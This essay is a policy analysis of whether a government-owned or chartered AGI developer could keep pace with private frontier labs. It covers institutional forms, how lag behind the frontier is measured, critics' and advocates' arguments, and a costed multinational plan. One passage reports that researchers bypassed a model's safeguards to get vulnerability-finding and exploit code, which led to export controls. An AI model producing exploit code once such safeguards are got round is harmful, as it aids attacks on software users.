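# Whether a chartered or public AGI developer could stay at the capability frontier

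## What a public or chartered AI developer would be, and how its distance from the frontier is measured

A public AI developer is an organisation that a government owns, or funds and directs, and that builds advanced AI systems itself. A chartered developer is a corporation created or licensed by a specific law, which also sets its purpose, powers and duties. In 2026 neither kind makes any of the world's most capable AI models; private companies do. Some writers on AI policy want that to change before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that a private company has a weak claim to make decisions that could affect all of humanity, and that competition pushes companies to release systems quickly.

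The main doubt about such proposals concerns speed. Public bodies tend to pay less than technology companies, buy equipment more slowly and wait for legislatures to approve their budgets. A public developer would probably also have binding safety duties to test, secure, restrict or delay a model, regardless of what its rivals do. Any of this could leave it behind the frontier, which is the capability of the best AI models at a given date. Its lag is the number of months since the frontier first reached the level of its current best model.

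### Five forms

Proposals for a public developer draw on at least five kinds of institution, and doubts about speed apply more to some than to others. NASA, the American space agency, is an ordinary government agency whose own staff are civil servants and whose budget Congress votes on every year. Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, is a contractor-run national laboratory. The Department of Energy owns it, but the staff work for Triad National Security, a company that two universities and the research organisation Battelle set up to run it, so they are not civil servants.

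Chartered corporations can be owned by the government or by private shareholders. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams and sell electricity. The government owns it, but its money comes from customers and bonds. Comsat, the Communications Satellite Corporation, was formed under a 1962 act that provided for a commercial satellite network. Private shareholders owned it, and under the act it was not a government agency.

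A utility-regulated developer would be a private company whose prices, returns and duties a regulator sets. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly until its break-up in 1984, worked this way when its laboratories invented the transistor. Airbus is an existing example of a multinational public-private company, and France, Germany and Spain together hold about a quarter of its shares. Belfield proposed a similar structure for AI, a partnership of the US government, allied democracies and leading Western companies. He mentioned Airbus and the satellite organisation Intelsat as analogies, but thought the F-35 fighter programme was a closer one. The United States leads that programme, and allies pay in at three tiers, which determine how much technology they receive and when they get their aircraft. He noted that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

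| Form and example | Who sets pay | Who approves spending | Whose purchasing rules apply | Who can dismiss the leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency (NASA) | Congress and the president, mostly through civil-service scales | Congress, every year | The federal government's | The president |
| Contractor-run national laboratory (Los Alamos) | The contractor, within what the Department of Energy agrees to reimburse | Congress, through the department's budget | The contractor's, with the department's approval | The contractor; the department can also replace the contractor |
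| Chartered corporation, state-owned (TVA) | Its board | Its board, under a debt ceiling that Congress sets | Its own, under a bidding clause in its charter | Its board; the president can remove board members |
| Chartered corporation, investor-owned (Comsat) | Its board | Its board; a federal regulator approved new capital and facilities | Its own; the regulator policed competition among suppliers | Its board, on which shareholders chose twelve of the original fifteen seats and the president three |
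| Utility-regulated private company (AT&T before 1984) | The company | The company; regulators decided which costs it could pass on to customers | The company's | Its board and shareholders |
| Multinational public-private company (Airbus) | The company | Its board; member governments lend towards new aircraft | The company's | Its board and shareholders, three states among them |

Civil-service salaries are a strong objection to an AI developer modeled on NASA but a very weak one to a developer modeled on Comsat. Los Alamos isn't bound by the civil-service pay scale but still depends on the yearly budget. TVA can operate without yearly budget funding only as long as it has something to sell. The rows describe existing or past institutions, and a legislature founding an AI developer could change the rules in any row.

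A law can impose safety duties on an agency, a chartered corporation or an ordinary private laboratory. These duties slow a public developer relative to its rivals only if the rivals are not subject to them, so a law that imposes the same duties on every domestic developer causes no lag between them.

Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project came first on five of them, including legitimacy and safety, and second on security, but it came last on feasibility, where the private project came first.

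### The frontier in December 2026, and what "keeping up" could mean

The leading publicly available model on 3 December 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. It scored 368 on the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Anthropic's closest American rivals, OpenAI and Google, are close behind. On a different Artificial Analysis scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and the best OpenAI and Google models then listed scored 53 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

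No developer at the frontier takes any of the five forms. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, but that doesn't make them chartered developers, since any founder can set up such a corporation under Delaware's general company law. No legislature wrote their duties, and no regulator sets their prices.

People who disagree about whether a public developer could keep up often have different targets in mind. The most demanding target, which a government that wants to be first must meet, is to match the best unreleased models, which companies are still testing or using internally. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" in which the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide, a course they consider unacceptably dangerous. Such a project would have to lead every rival, including those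 that publish nothing. They list how to measure the US lead as an unanswered question.

Outsiders see little of what frontier companies have not released, and the companies have a commercial reason to keep it that way. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a Berkeley non-profit, had high-level access to the company and could publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help other AI developers move faster; a public developer trying to catch up would be among them.

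Matching the best publicly available models is a lower standard. It would be enough for a developer meant to give hospitals, schools and ministries a service as good as what they could buy.

A fast follower aims lower still, to stay a short and steady time behind the frontier. The newsletter Interconnects describes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, as in "a state of perpetual catch-up". Once such a model can do a task, the task becomes far cheaper, while the best closed models move on to more valuable tasks. A developer that stayed six months behind for ten years would have succeeded as a fast follower but failed from the start as a national project of the kind Barnett and Scher describe.

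### Measuring the lag

A model's lag behind the frontier is the time since a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high or higher on a common scale.

Raschka applied this to open-weight models, which are the best-measured followers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led them on 3 December with a score of 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Moonshot and Amazon are both private companies, so these lags show what well-funded developers outside the leading group manage, and a public developer might do better or worse. A lag is evidence about a developer only if it trained the model itself, since a ministry could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and be about three months behind the frontier without having trained anything.

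The measured lag depends on the date used. Kimi's lag was 52 days on 23 October, when customers could first use the model through Moonshot's own service, 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights, and 93 days by 3 December. A model's score is fixed, so the lag grows by a day each day until the developer releases a better model. A developer that launches each model two months behind and releases one every six months is therefore between two and eight months behind, and about five on average. Launch-day figures understate this average, especially for developers that release less often.

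The measured gap also depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, which may explain part of the difference.

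Estimates for older models can differ by months. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, in July 2024, 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and Raschka puts it that far behind the frontier at launch. The research firm SemiAnalysis, using other tests, found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, about seven months after GPT-4o came out.

All of these are lags behind publicly available models. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If so, the lag behind their best unreleased models is longer, by an amount nobody outside the laboratories can compute.

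### From months to capability

How much a three-month lag matters depends on how fast the frontier moves. The most widely used gauge of that progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes 50% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators time paid professionals on each task, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve for its chance of success as tasks get longer. In the basic version, the log-odds of success are a − b × log₂(task length). The horizon is the task length at which the odds are even and the log-odds are therefore zero, which is 2^(a/b).

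*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

A doubling time turns a lag into a ratio. If the frontier's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, then a developer that is L months behind has the horizon the frontier had L months ago, and the frontier's horizon is longer than its own by a factor of

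2^(L/3.6).

| Lag | Frontier tasks are longer by a factor of | Follower's horizon if the frontier's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | 100 | 16 minutes |

By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag is a modest handicap. It can handle tasks of two working days, while the frontier model can handle tasks of nearly four. A two-year lag is much more serious, because a model that far behind could take over only an errand when the frontier model could take over a small project.

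The bottom rows are less reliable than the top ones because any error in the doubling time compounds as the lag grows. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Even so, a 10% error either way spreads the two-year figure from about 67 to about 170. ErnestScribbler also found that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this matters less here because the error cancels out of the ratio if it affects leader and follower equally.

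The pace has also changed over time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four in 2024. At seven months, a two-year lag would mean a factor of 11. METR's recent figures suggest a pace between that and the formula's. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and rose to 27 hours over the next twenty months, doubling every 4.2 months on average. The formula would have predicted a 47-fold rise. METR changed its tasks along the way, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a factor of 100 is somewhat high for two years.

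The trend could just as well steepen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic as finding that capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a three-month lag would put a developer as far behind in capability as a six-month lag does now.

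Equal ratios do not always mean equal gaps in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Above half an hour, equal ratios do correspond to nearly equal gaps in difficulty, and every row of the table except the last is in that range.

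The narrow range of tasks is a more serious limit. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with results a program can score. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, and worse performance on messier work. Data on the longest tasks are also thin. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. A constant exaggeration would again cancel out of the ratio. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than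 the extrapolations imply. If he is right about that, each month of lag means a smaller gap in practical work than the formula implies.

Finally, the conversion takes its lag from the Progress Index and its doubling time from METR's tasks, so it assumes that a model three months behind on the index is also three months behind on the tasks. The private benchmarks give some reason to doubt that assumption. If the lag were eight to ten months, the factor for the best open-weight models would be between 5 and 7 instead of 1.8.

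## The views that it would trail, and that it need not lead

Many people who write about public AI developers expect them to lag behind private companies, or would not mind if they did. Sceptics conclude that a government should not set one up, or that it could not close the gap soon. Advocates of public AI, by which they mean AI that public institutions fund, run and answer for, think leading is the wrong goal.

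### The case against trying

Adam Thierer makes the broadest case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He calls markets "a discovery process" in which firms try many ideas at once and competition shows which of them work. A few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. If a government owned the developers, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to fund. Thierer expects them to stick with what exists, because "bureaucracies excel at preserving existing structures and procedures". A developer run that way would fall behind whenever someone else found a better approach.

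He objects to partial ownership too. The Trump administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. In July the R Street Institute added that, according to research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, state-owned enterprises chronically underperform, and do worse as the government's share rises. It also listed failed European state projects, including the Concorde airliner and Minitel, the French online service. These two are odd evidence that state projects lag technically, since both were ahead of their time. They failed later, when they could not sell or adapt.

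Much of Thierer's argument is against a government takeover of the industry. A single public developer competing with private ones would let the discovery process continue and would be one more entrant, though in his view a poor one.

Frey (2025) gives a more qualified version in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, arguing that central bureaucracies are good at catching up with existing technology, while decentralised systems are better at inventing new technology. In Zelenograd, the Soviet answer to Silicon Valley, Moscow officials directed the research, while engineers in California moved between start-ups trying different things. Japan's closely coordinated manufacturers made their car workers 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, but the same coordination slowed the move to software. Frey is writing about whole economies, and he also worries about concentration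 among private AI companies. Applied to a single laboratory, his argument suggests that a public developer could be decent at quickly matching advances made elsewhere but bad at leading.

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood draws on his experience as a supercomputing engineer who worked at NERSC, a US government computing centre, before he joined Microsoft. He was responding to *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), which Alex Pascal co-wrote for a policy group at Vanderbilt University. That report proposed that the US government build its own AI, from chips to applications, and regulate private AI companies like utilities. It said that public AI would complement private AI, which Lockwood finds very hard to distinguish from "compete against, poorly". He considers staffing the biggest obstacle, and thinks the report treats it as a matter of "cutting a bigger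 check".

In a separate set of notes, Lockwood writes that government "will never catch up" because its users put less pressure on it than paying customers put on a company. If a government supercomputer arrives late, some scientists wait another six to twelve months for a bigger simulation, while people in the AI industry make fortunes on leads of a few months. He would have governments stick to scientific computing and the parts of AI in which they have a special interest, such as safety and security.

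Lockwood says he is neither an AI expert nor a policy specialist, and he offers few measurements. He also defends the contractor-run national laboratories, which he thinks have worked well with industry for decades. He objects to the Vanderbilt report partly because he believes it would pull the laboratories' work into the federal government and slow it down.

In the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), a reply to the commentator Ezra Klein's proposal for a public option, the economist Jeremy Nighohossian predicts that a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished". He cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health-insurance site, and the tax authority's ageing software. Those were failures of administrative IT, and even Lockwood thinks it a mistake to liken leadership in AI to launching such a website. Nighohossian argues more convincingly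 that legislators would fight over which district gets the data centre, or fight to keep it out of their own.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, shares the doubt about talent but doesn't draw the same conclusion. A Canadian parliamentary committee asked him how government could become as technically competent as the AI companies. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he replied that the imbalance in talent is "not something that can easily be corrected" and would take a long time to fix. His first step would be to regulate the companies more seriously. His doubt applies even more strongly to a public developer, which he was not discussing, because a laboratory needs more top researchers than a regulator does. A follower also has less to copy now because, as Krueger noted, the companies release very little of their research, whereas they published most of it until about five years ago.

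### Where the delay would come from

These predictions rest on the incentives of officials and their overseers, starting with the incentive to avoid blame. The Hoover Institution explains that a drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by keeping a useful one off the market. A harmful drug leaves identifiable victims and brings headlines, but patients who die waiting for a useful one rarely know that it would have saved them. Econlib's *asymmetric accountability* treats the resulting caution as rational self-protection, not incompetence.

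Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the US drug agency, said he could not find any case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, though hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. Pandolfi quotes him in *The Invisible Graveyard* and suggests that approving beta blockers three years later than Britain may have led to about 30,000 American deaths.

Elected politicians judge managers in a similarly lopsided way. Poul Nielsen and Donald Moynihan found that performance data made politicians more willing to hold managers responsible, but only when the data showed poor performance (described in The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise*). Elston and Bevan (2019) add that voters judge decisions with hindsight, which makes politicians prefer small changes to risky replacements.

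For an AI developer, the equivalent of the harmful drug is a model that helps someone commit a crime, and the equivalent of the delayed drug is a model that comes out six months late. An official who could order another round of tests would have good reason to do so. But the harm from a late drug is hard to see, whereas outside testers would soon publish a public developer's lag. A legislature that had told the developer to stay within six months of the frontier could see that it had missed the target and hold hearings about that too. The blame argument is therefore weaker if the founding law sets a target for speed.

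A chartered company would also face this pressure if politicians appointed its managers or could summon them to explain themselves. Critics blame private companies too, but a private company also loses customers when it is late, which gives its managers a reason to move faster.

Public bodies also answer to people who want different things, and Tirole (1993) explains in *The Internal Organization of Government* why this weakens their managers' incentives. A company's owners mainly want profit. An agency has several goals, some of which nobody can measure, and the public disagrees about them and changes its mind. No share price shows how well the agency is doing. If a government rewards managers only for what it can measure, they will neglect the rest. Benchmark scores are easier to measure than safety, so paying a developer's managers by benchmark would encourage them to skimp on safety.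 Fixed salaries avoid that problem but remove much of the pressure for speed.

One of Tirole's reasons hardly applies to AI. He points out that many agencies are monopolies, so nobody can compare their performance with anyone else's. A public AI developer would have private rivals to be measured against, unless the government nationalised those as well.

The masters may also give conflicting orders. The American Interest's *principled agents* (2013) gives the example of a public utility whose commercial customers want efficient service at cost, while politicians want cheap service for the poor customers they represent. A defence ministry might want a public AI developer to keep its methods secret, while a science ministry might want them published. Lockwood says that government is slow because "it works by consensus" and so moves at the pace of its slowest thinker.

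Tirole, however, gives a reason to have more than one body oversee a public enterprise. A lenient ministry can oversee it in normal times, and a strict finance ministry can take over if the enterprise overspends. The threat of that switch disciplines the managers. He also stresses that public bodies and private companies differ only in degree.

Like a public agency, a utility-regulated developer could get conflicting orders, because it would answer to both its shareholders and its regulator. Thierer, drawing on the economist Alfred Kahn, adds that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with the companies already in that industry. Kahn later ran the board that regulated American airlines and decided that the only remedy was to abolish it. A regulator that protected an AI developer from newcomers might reduce the developer's lag behind its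 domestic rivals by slowing them, while foreign developers pulled further ahead.

The forms differ more sharply in the equity they can offer. An agency has no shares to give its researchers, and neither does a corporation the government owns outright. A developer built like Comsat or AT&T could pay partly in stock, but the stock would be worth less if a regulator capped the company's returns. Krueger says AI companies can pay so much because investors expect them to build AGI and make trillions of dollars, and a cap would rule out returns on that scale. But according to The American Interest, staff with a strong shared culture and clear goals will "resist lucrative offers from the private sector".

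The remaining source of delay is funding for the next model. A private company can fund it from sales, while an agency depends on what the legislature grants, however popular its current model is. Lockwood complains of budget swings of 8%, and asks what would happen to a data centre full of AI chips when Congress failed to pass a budget. During one such lapse, he was still paid only because he worked for a contractor.

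Besides paying, users provide questions and corrections that help a developer improve its models, and private platforms mostly keep this data to themselves. Lack of user data is the one source of delay that a chartered company could avoid altogether, if it sold its services as the Tennessee Valley Authority sells electricity. It would face the same delay again if its charter required it to give its models away.

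### Public AI for other ends

In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, called for a public option that would counterbalance corporate AI without replacing it. Even without being the best, a public model could guarantee everyone access, as public roads and the postal service do, and private services would have to be better than it to compete.

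Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, go much further. They want the government to take over both companies, but only if investors conclude that the business can't be profitable and the companies collapse. Both companies filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. Schneier and Sanders doubt that the business can be profitable. A frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models perform so similarly that prices stay low, and open-source and Chinese rivals a few months behind give theirs away.

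They would split the companies in two. One part would develop models as national laboratories do, under the oversight of Congress, which already manages $200 billion of research and development. The other would run the computing like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and nationwide distribution. Regulators would balance users' fees against the need to raise money for new equipment.

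Employees would be paid in line with the civil service, and those "not satisfied with that can go elsewhere". Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes. The laboratories would take no money from advertisers, train only on properly licensed data, and limit training according to its cost and public benefit. They would try to make AI as useful as possible to society. Schneier and Sanders call the pursuit of AGI "fanciful" and "anti-social".

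This plan includes almost every source of delay that the sceptics describe. Researchers would lose their equity, and Congress would control the research budget. The computing utility would earn money from users, but Schneier and Sanders mention spending it on infrastructure, not on new models. Their pay rule is also stricter than the one at contractor-run national laboratories such as Los Alamos.

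Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, also wants the government to take over the AI companies, but he rejects any bailout and bases his case on the danger the companies pose. A government that acted on his argument would not have to wait for a crash. It might well act while private laboratories were still paying high salaries, so more of the staff could leave for better-paid jobs.

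Other advocates do not want to take over any company. In *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) write that public AI "is not about replacing private labs". They argue that an open-weight model is of little use unless someone pays for the chips to run it, adapts it to a task and keeps it up to date, which few organisations can afford to do on a large scale. They want public institutions to do this work so that access does not depend on a company's goodwill. Alibaba, for example, withdrew the free version of its coding tool Qwen Code in April 2026. Tan and colleagues reply to those who prefer regulation that it can curb harmful behaviour but does little to guarantee access.

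They also address the charge that public projects are slow, inefficient, prone to capture and unable to attract talent, which they call "a valid concern". They reply that well-governed public institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope, and that governments already spend money on AI and could spend it better. They add that public AI doesn't have to mean a government department, since public money could support non-profits or a multinational body modelled on Airbus.

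The examples show that public institutions can do very difficult technical work, but not that they can keep pace with rich competitors, because no company was racing to launch a telescope like Hubble. Lockwood makes the same point about the Moon landing, arguing that the US government has been a great innovator where there was no commercial interest, whereas there is plenty in AI. But Tan and colleagues mainly want public institutions to run and maintain models, and speed matters much less for that.

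Advocates of public AI disagree about how much lag is acceptable. Tarkowski and Sieker (2026), in *European Public AI*, write that matching the strongest commercial models "may not be feasible – or even desirable" for the European Union, since the money could go to other priorities. Yet they want a family of public models that aims to stay "at or near the frontier". In effect they propose a fast follower, and they think it is affordable because of techniques such as distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, aims higher, for an open research commons "ambitious enough to matter", which he says will need frontier-scale computing and top talent. If he is right, the advocates face the same hiring and computing problems as a government that wants to lead.

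### If the researchers leave

Schneier and Sanders can accept researchers leaving only if no private or foreign rival gains a lead that matters by hiring them. They partly recognize this, writing that dissatisfied employees can go elsewhere "if the business models of any remaining private labs still support ...". In their scenario, investors have just given up on OpenAI and Anthropic, so other AI companies would probably be making fewer and lower offers.

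But some rivals would survive such a crash. Google, whose models are close to the frontier, could keep hiring because it earns most of its money from advertising. Developers abroad could keep hiring too. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* warns that top talent "might well flee" to other countries once American companies stop pursuing profit. That is conjecture, but Schneier and Sanders give no reason to expect otherwise.

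If the nationalised laboratories stood still, a foreign rival could soon catch up with them. Moonshot would make up its lag in about three months if it improved as fast as the frontier has been moving, even without hiring any of their staff. Getting ahead could be harder, because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. Schneier and Sanders cite the closeness of Chinese rivals as a reason the American companies may fail, but it is also the main danger to the pair's own plan.

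Whether a rival's lead would matter depends on what AI becomes. Schneier and Sanders do not take AGI seriously, and Tarkowski and Sieker treat AI as a "normal technology" with gradual effects. On that view, a hospital that uses last year's model is no worse off than one that uses last year's computers. If AGI is possible, a rival that built it first could gain military or political power that no public service would offset.

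Even without AGI, lagging behind the frontier makes a developer's models less useful, and usefulness is the goal that Schneier and Sanders choose. At the frontier's recent pace, a model one year behind can handle tasks only about a tenth as long as a frontier model can. A ministry with a large project would have good reason to pay for the private frontier model.

Download figures suggest that people choose stronger models, even among free ones. Tan and colleagues report that in late January 2026 a small Llama model from Meta had about 6 million downloads a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, and 170,000 for a model in the non-profit OLMo family. One exception is CLAP, a model for language and audio from the non-profit LAION, with 14 million downloads a month. LAION had access to public supercomputers, and Tan and colleagues cite it as evidence that such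 projects can match private ones. These figures fit the idea that users will take a publicly backed model when it is about as good as the alternatives, but they give less support to the idea that users will accept a weaker one because it is public.

### What each camp predicts

If the sceptics are right, a public developer will lose researchers faster than it can replace them, and it will get its computing power late. Its models will be well behind when they come out, and the lag will grow with each model. Frey's argument implies, more specifically, that the lag should stay fairly steady while developers scale up known methods and widen when someone finds a new one.

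The sceptics disagree about legal form. Lockwood's defence of contractor-run laboratories implies that such laboratories would do better than an ordinary agency. Thierer expects partial ownership or utility regulation to help little. If a public developer trained its own models and stayed within a few months of the frontier for several years, that would be strong evidence against both views.

Most advocates of public AI can accept a lag, but their case depends on it settling at a tolerable number of months. It also depends on schools, ministries and researchers being willing to use a public model that is somewhat behind because it is open or because no company can take it away. If those institutions keep buying private models when an adequate public one is free, the advocates have misjudged what users want.

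Only an actual nationalisation could fully test Schneier and Sanders's plan. They predict that enough researchers would stay for the mission, and that those who left would make little difference. The plan would fail if, within a few years, former OpenAI and Anthropic staff at Google or abroad built models good enough to draw users away from the public ones.

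## The views that it could keep up, with a company's freedoms or with its rivals merged in

Some supporters of a public developer agree with the sceptics that a government agency would fall behind. They want governments to fund the developer but let it hire, buy and make decisions as a private company does. Other writers expect the leading private laboratories to join a government-led project, either because they agree to merge or because the project gets the newest chips and they don't. Both groups think a public developer could be at the frontier rather than some months behind it.

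### The Fable 5 cutoff

The most detailed plan for a company-like developer was a response to an American decision in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted cybersecurity partners could use it. On 12 June the US government put both under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

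The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. In a statement carried by ABC News (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026), the company complained that the order did not specify the security concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

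The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models. Sobhan adds that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

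Anton Leicht, a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote *The Moonshot* (2026) while the models were still offline. He argued that America's allies had lost access as a side effect of a domestic dispute, and that nobody in Washington had seriously considered the allies. If frontier AI gives whoever controls it a decisive economic and military advantage, and allies can't rely on American models, then a country needs its own frontier developer, however high the cost. Leicht counts himself among those who have disputed these premises, but he thought the evidence for them was growing.

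The cutoff is better evidence that access is unreliable than that having a frontier model is decisive. It showed how suddenly Americans as well as foreigners can lose access to a model. But it lasted less than three weeks, too short to show what a country loses by going without the best model.

### A $500 billion company

Leicht's plan is for middle powers, countries with large economies but no frontier developer. He thinks none of them alone could afford the project or resist American pressure to drop it. The European Union, Canada and Australia would start it. He doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would risk their relations with the United States now, but they could join later.

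In the terms used earlier, the result would be a multinational public-private company, owned almost entirely by the public at first. A handful of founders, chosen mainly for their judgement about research, would run it much as the successful American laboratories are run. It would buy companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere for their staff and data, but would not keep their structures, because those companies have not reached the frontier. Each government would appoint a "czar" of ministerial rank to represent it and keep its officials out of the technical work. If the company succeeded, governments could sell some of their shares. A government that left early would lose what it had put in.

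| Item | Cost over four years, $ billion | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political support | 80 | Cheaper electricity, payments to host regions and to people whom the project harms |
| People | 65 | Founders, about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff |
| Existing companies | 25 | Roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector |
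| Temporary computing | 25 | Rented chips and government supercomputers until the data centres open |
| Energy | 13 | $3 billion for electricity, $10 billion for grids and power stations |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | Use of American coding agents for the first 18 months |
| **Total** | **486–511** | |

The items add up to roughly Leicht's total of $500 billion, but the $10 billion he budgets for 150 senior researchers doesn't match the salaries he proposes. At $5–8 million a year each, they would cost $3–4.8 billion over four years, while $10 billion would pay each of them nearly $17 million a year. Correcting the error saves at most $7 billion, a little over 1% of the budget.

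Pay for the 3,000 technical staff matters more. Leicht allows about $40 billion for them, or $3.3 million per person per year, reasoning that the project must pay in cash what American laboratories pay in shares. Cutting that average by $1 million would save $12 billion in total. The rest of the staff bill is $2.5 billion for seven founders and at least $10 billion to compensate recruits for shares they would forfeit by leaving their employers.

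Leicht's electricity budget of $3 billion over four years looks too low. Data centres drawing 5.5 gigawatts use about 48 million megawatt-hours a year at full power. At $60 a megawatt-hour, that costs $2.9 billion, so the budget would last about a year. It could be enough if most of the chips arrived late in the four years, but then the researchers would have to wait for them.

All of these are small next to the cost of the chips, which is well over half the budget. If the chips cost 20% more than Leicht expects, the project needs another $55–60 billion, almost as much as its whole staff bill. He estimates the chip cost by assuming that the project needs about as much computing power as one major American laboratory has already scheduled. The project would serve fewer customers than the laboratory but might do more research. Leicht says he is no expert on chips and could be far off, though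 he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

He expects this money to produce a first, rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening. If things go well, the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after starting. He thinks governments can build quickly when they have to, and points out that Germany built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis.

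Leicht writes that having a frontier model "helps for about three months". After that the company has to train the next one, and the American laboratories pay for theirs partly from sales to a huge number of customers. He expects governments to keep subsidising the project at first, and perhaps to push their own industries towards its models. But the $500 billion covers only reaching the frontier, and staying there would take more funding unless the company found enough customers.

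The project would also depend on the United States for its chips. Washington could stop the sales with export controls, and a government that had just taken its own country's leading model offline might well do so. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten, in return, to withhold the European equipment that American chipmaking relies on, above all the lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia would then have a strong interest in lobbying to keep both trades open. Leicht calls this "a highly risky bet", because the same countries could otherwise use that leverage to secure access to American models.

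Even without American interference, a large budget and a company's freedoms may not be enough. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have had both. Leicht himself reports that Meta's laboratory is caught up in internal quarrels and that xAI is renting out its computing power to Anthropic. He replies that companies lose interest when second place isn't profitable, whereas governments that want the technology for their security would carry on. This explains only why a public developer might persist for longer. To make its research better, he relies on recruiting exceptional founders whom other researchers want to follow.

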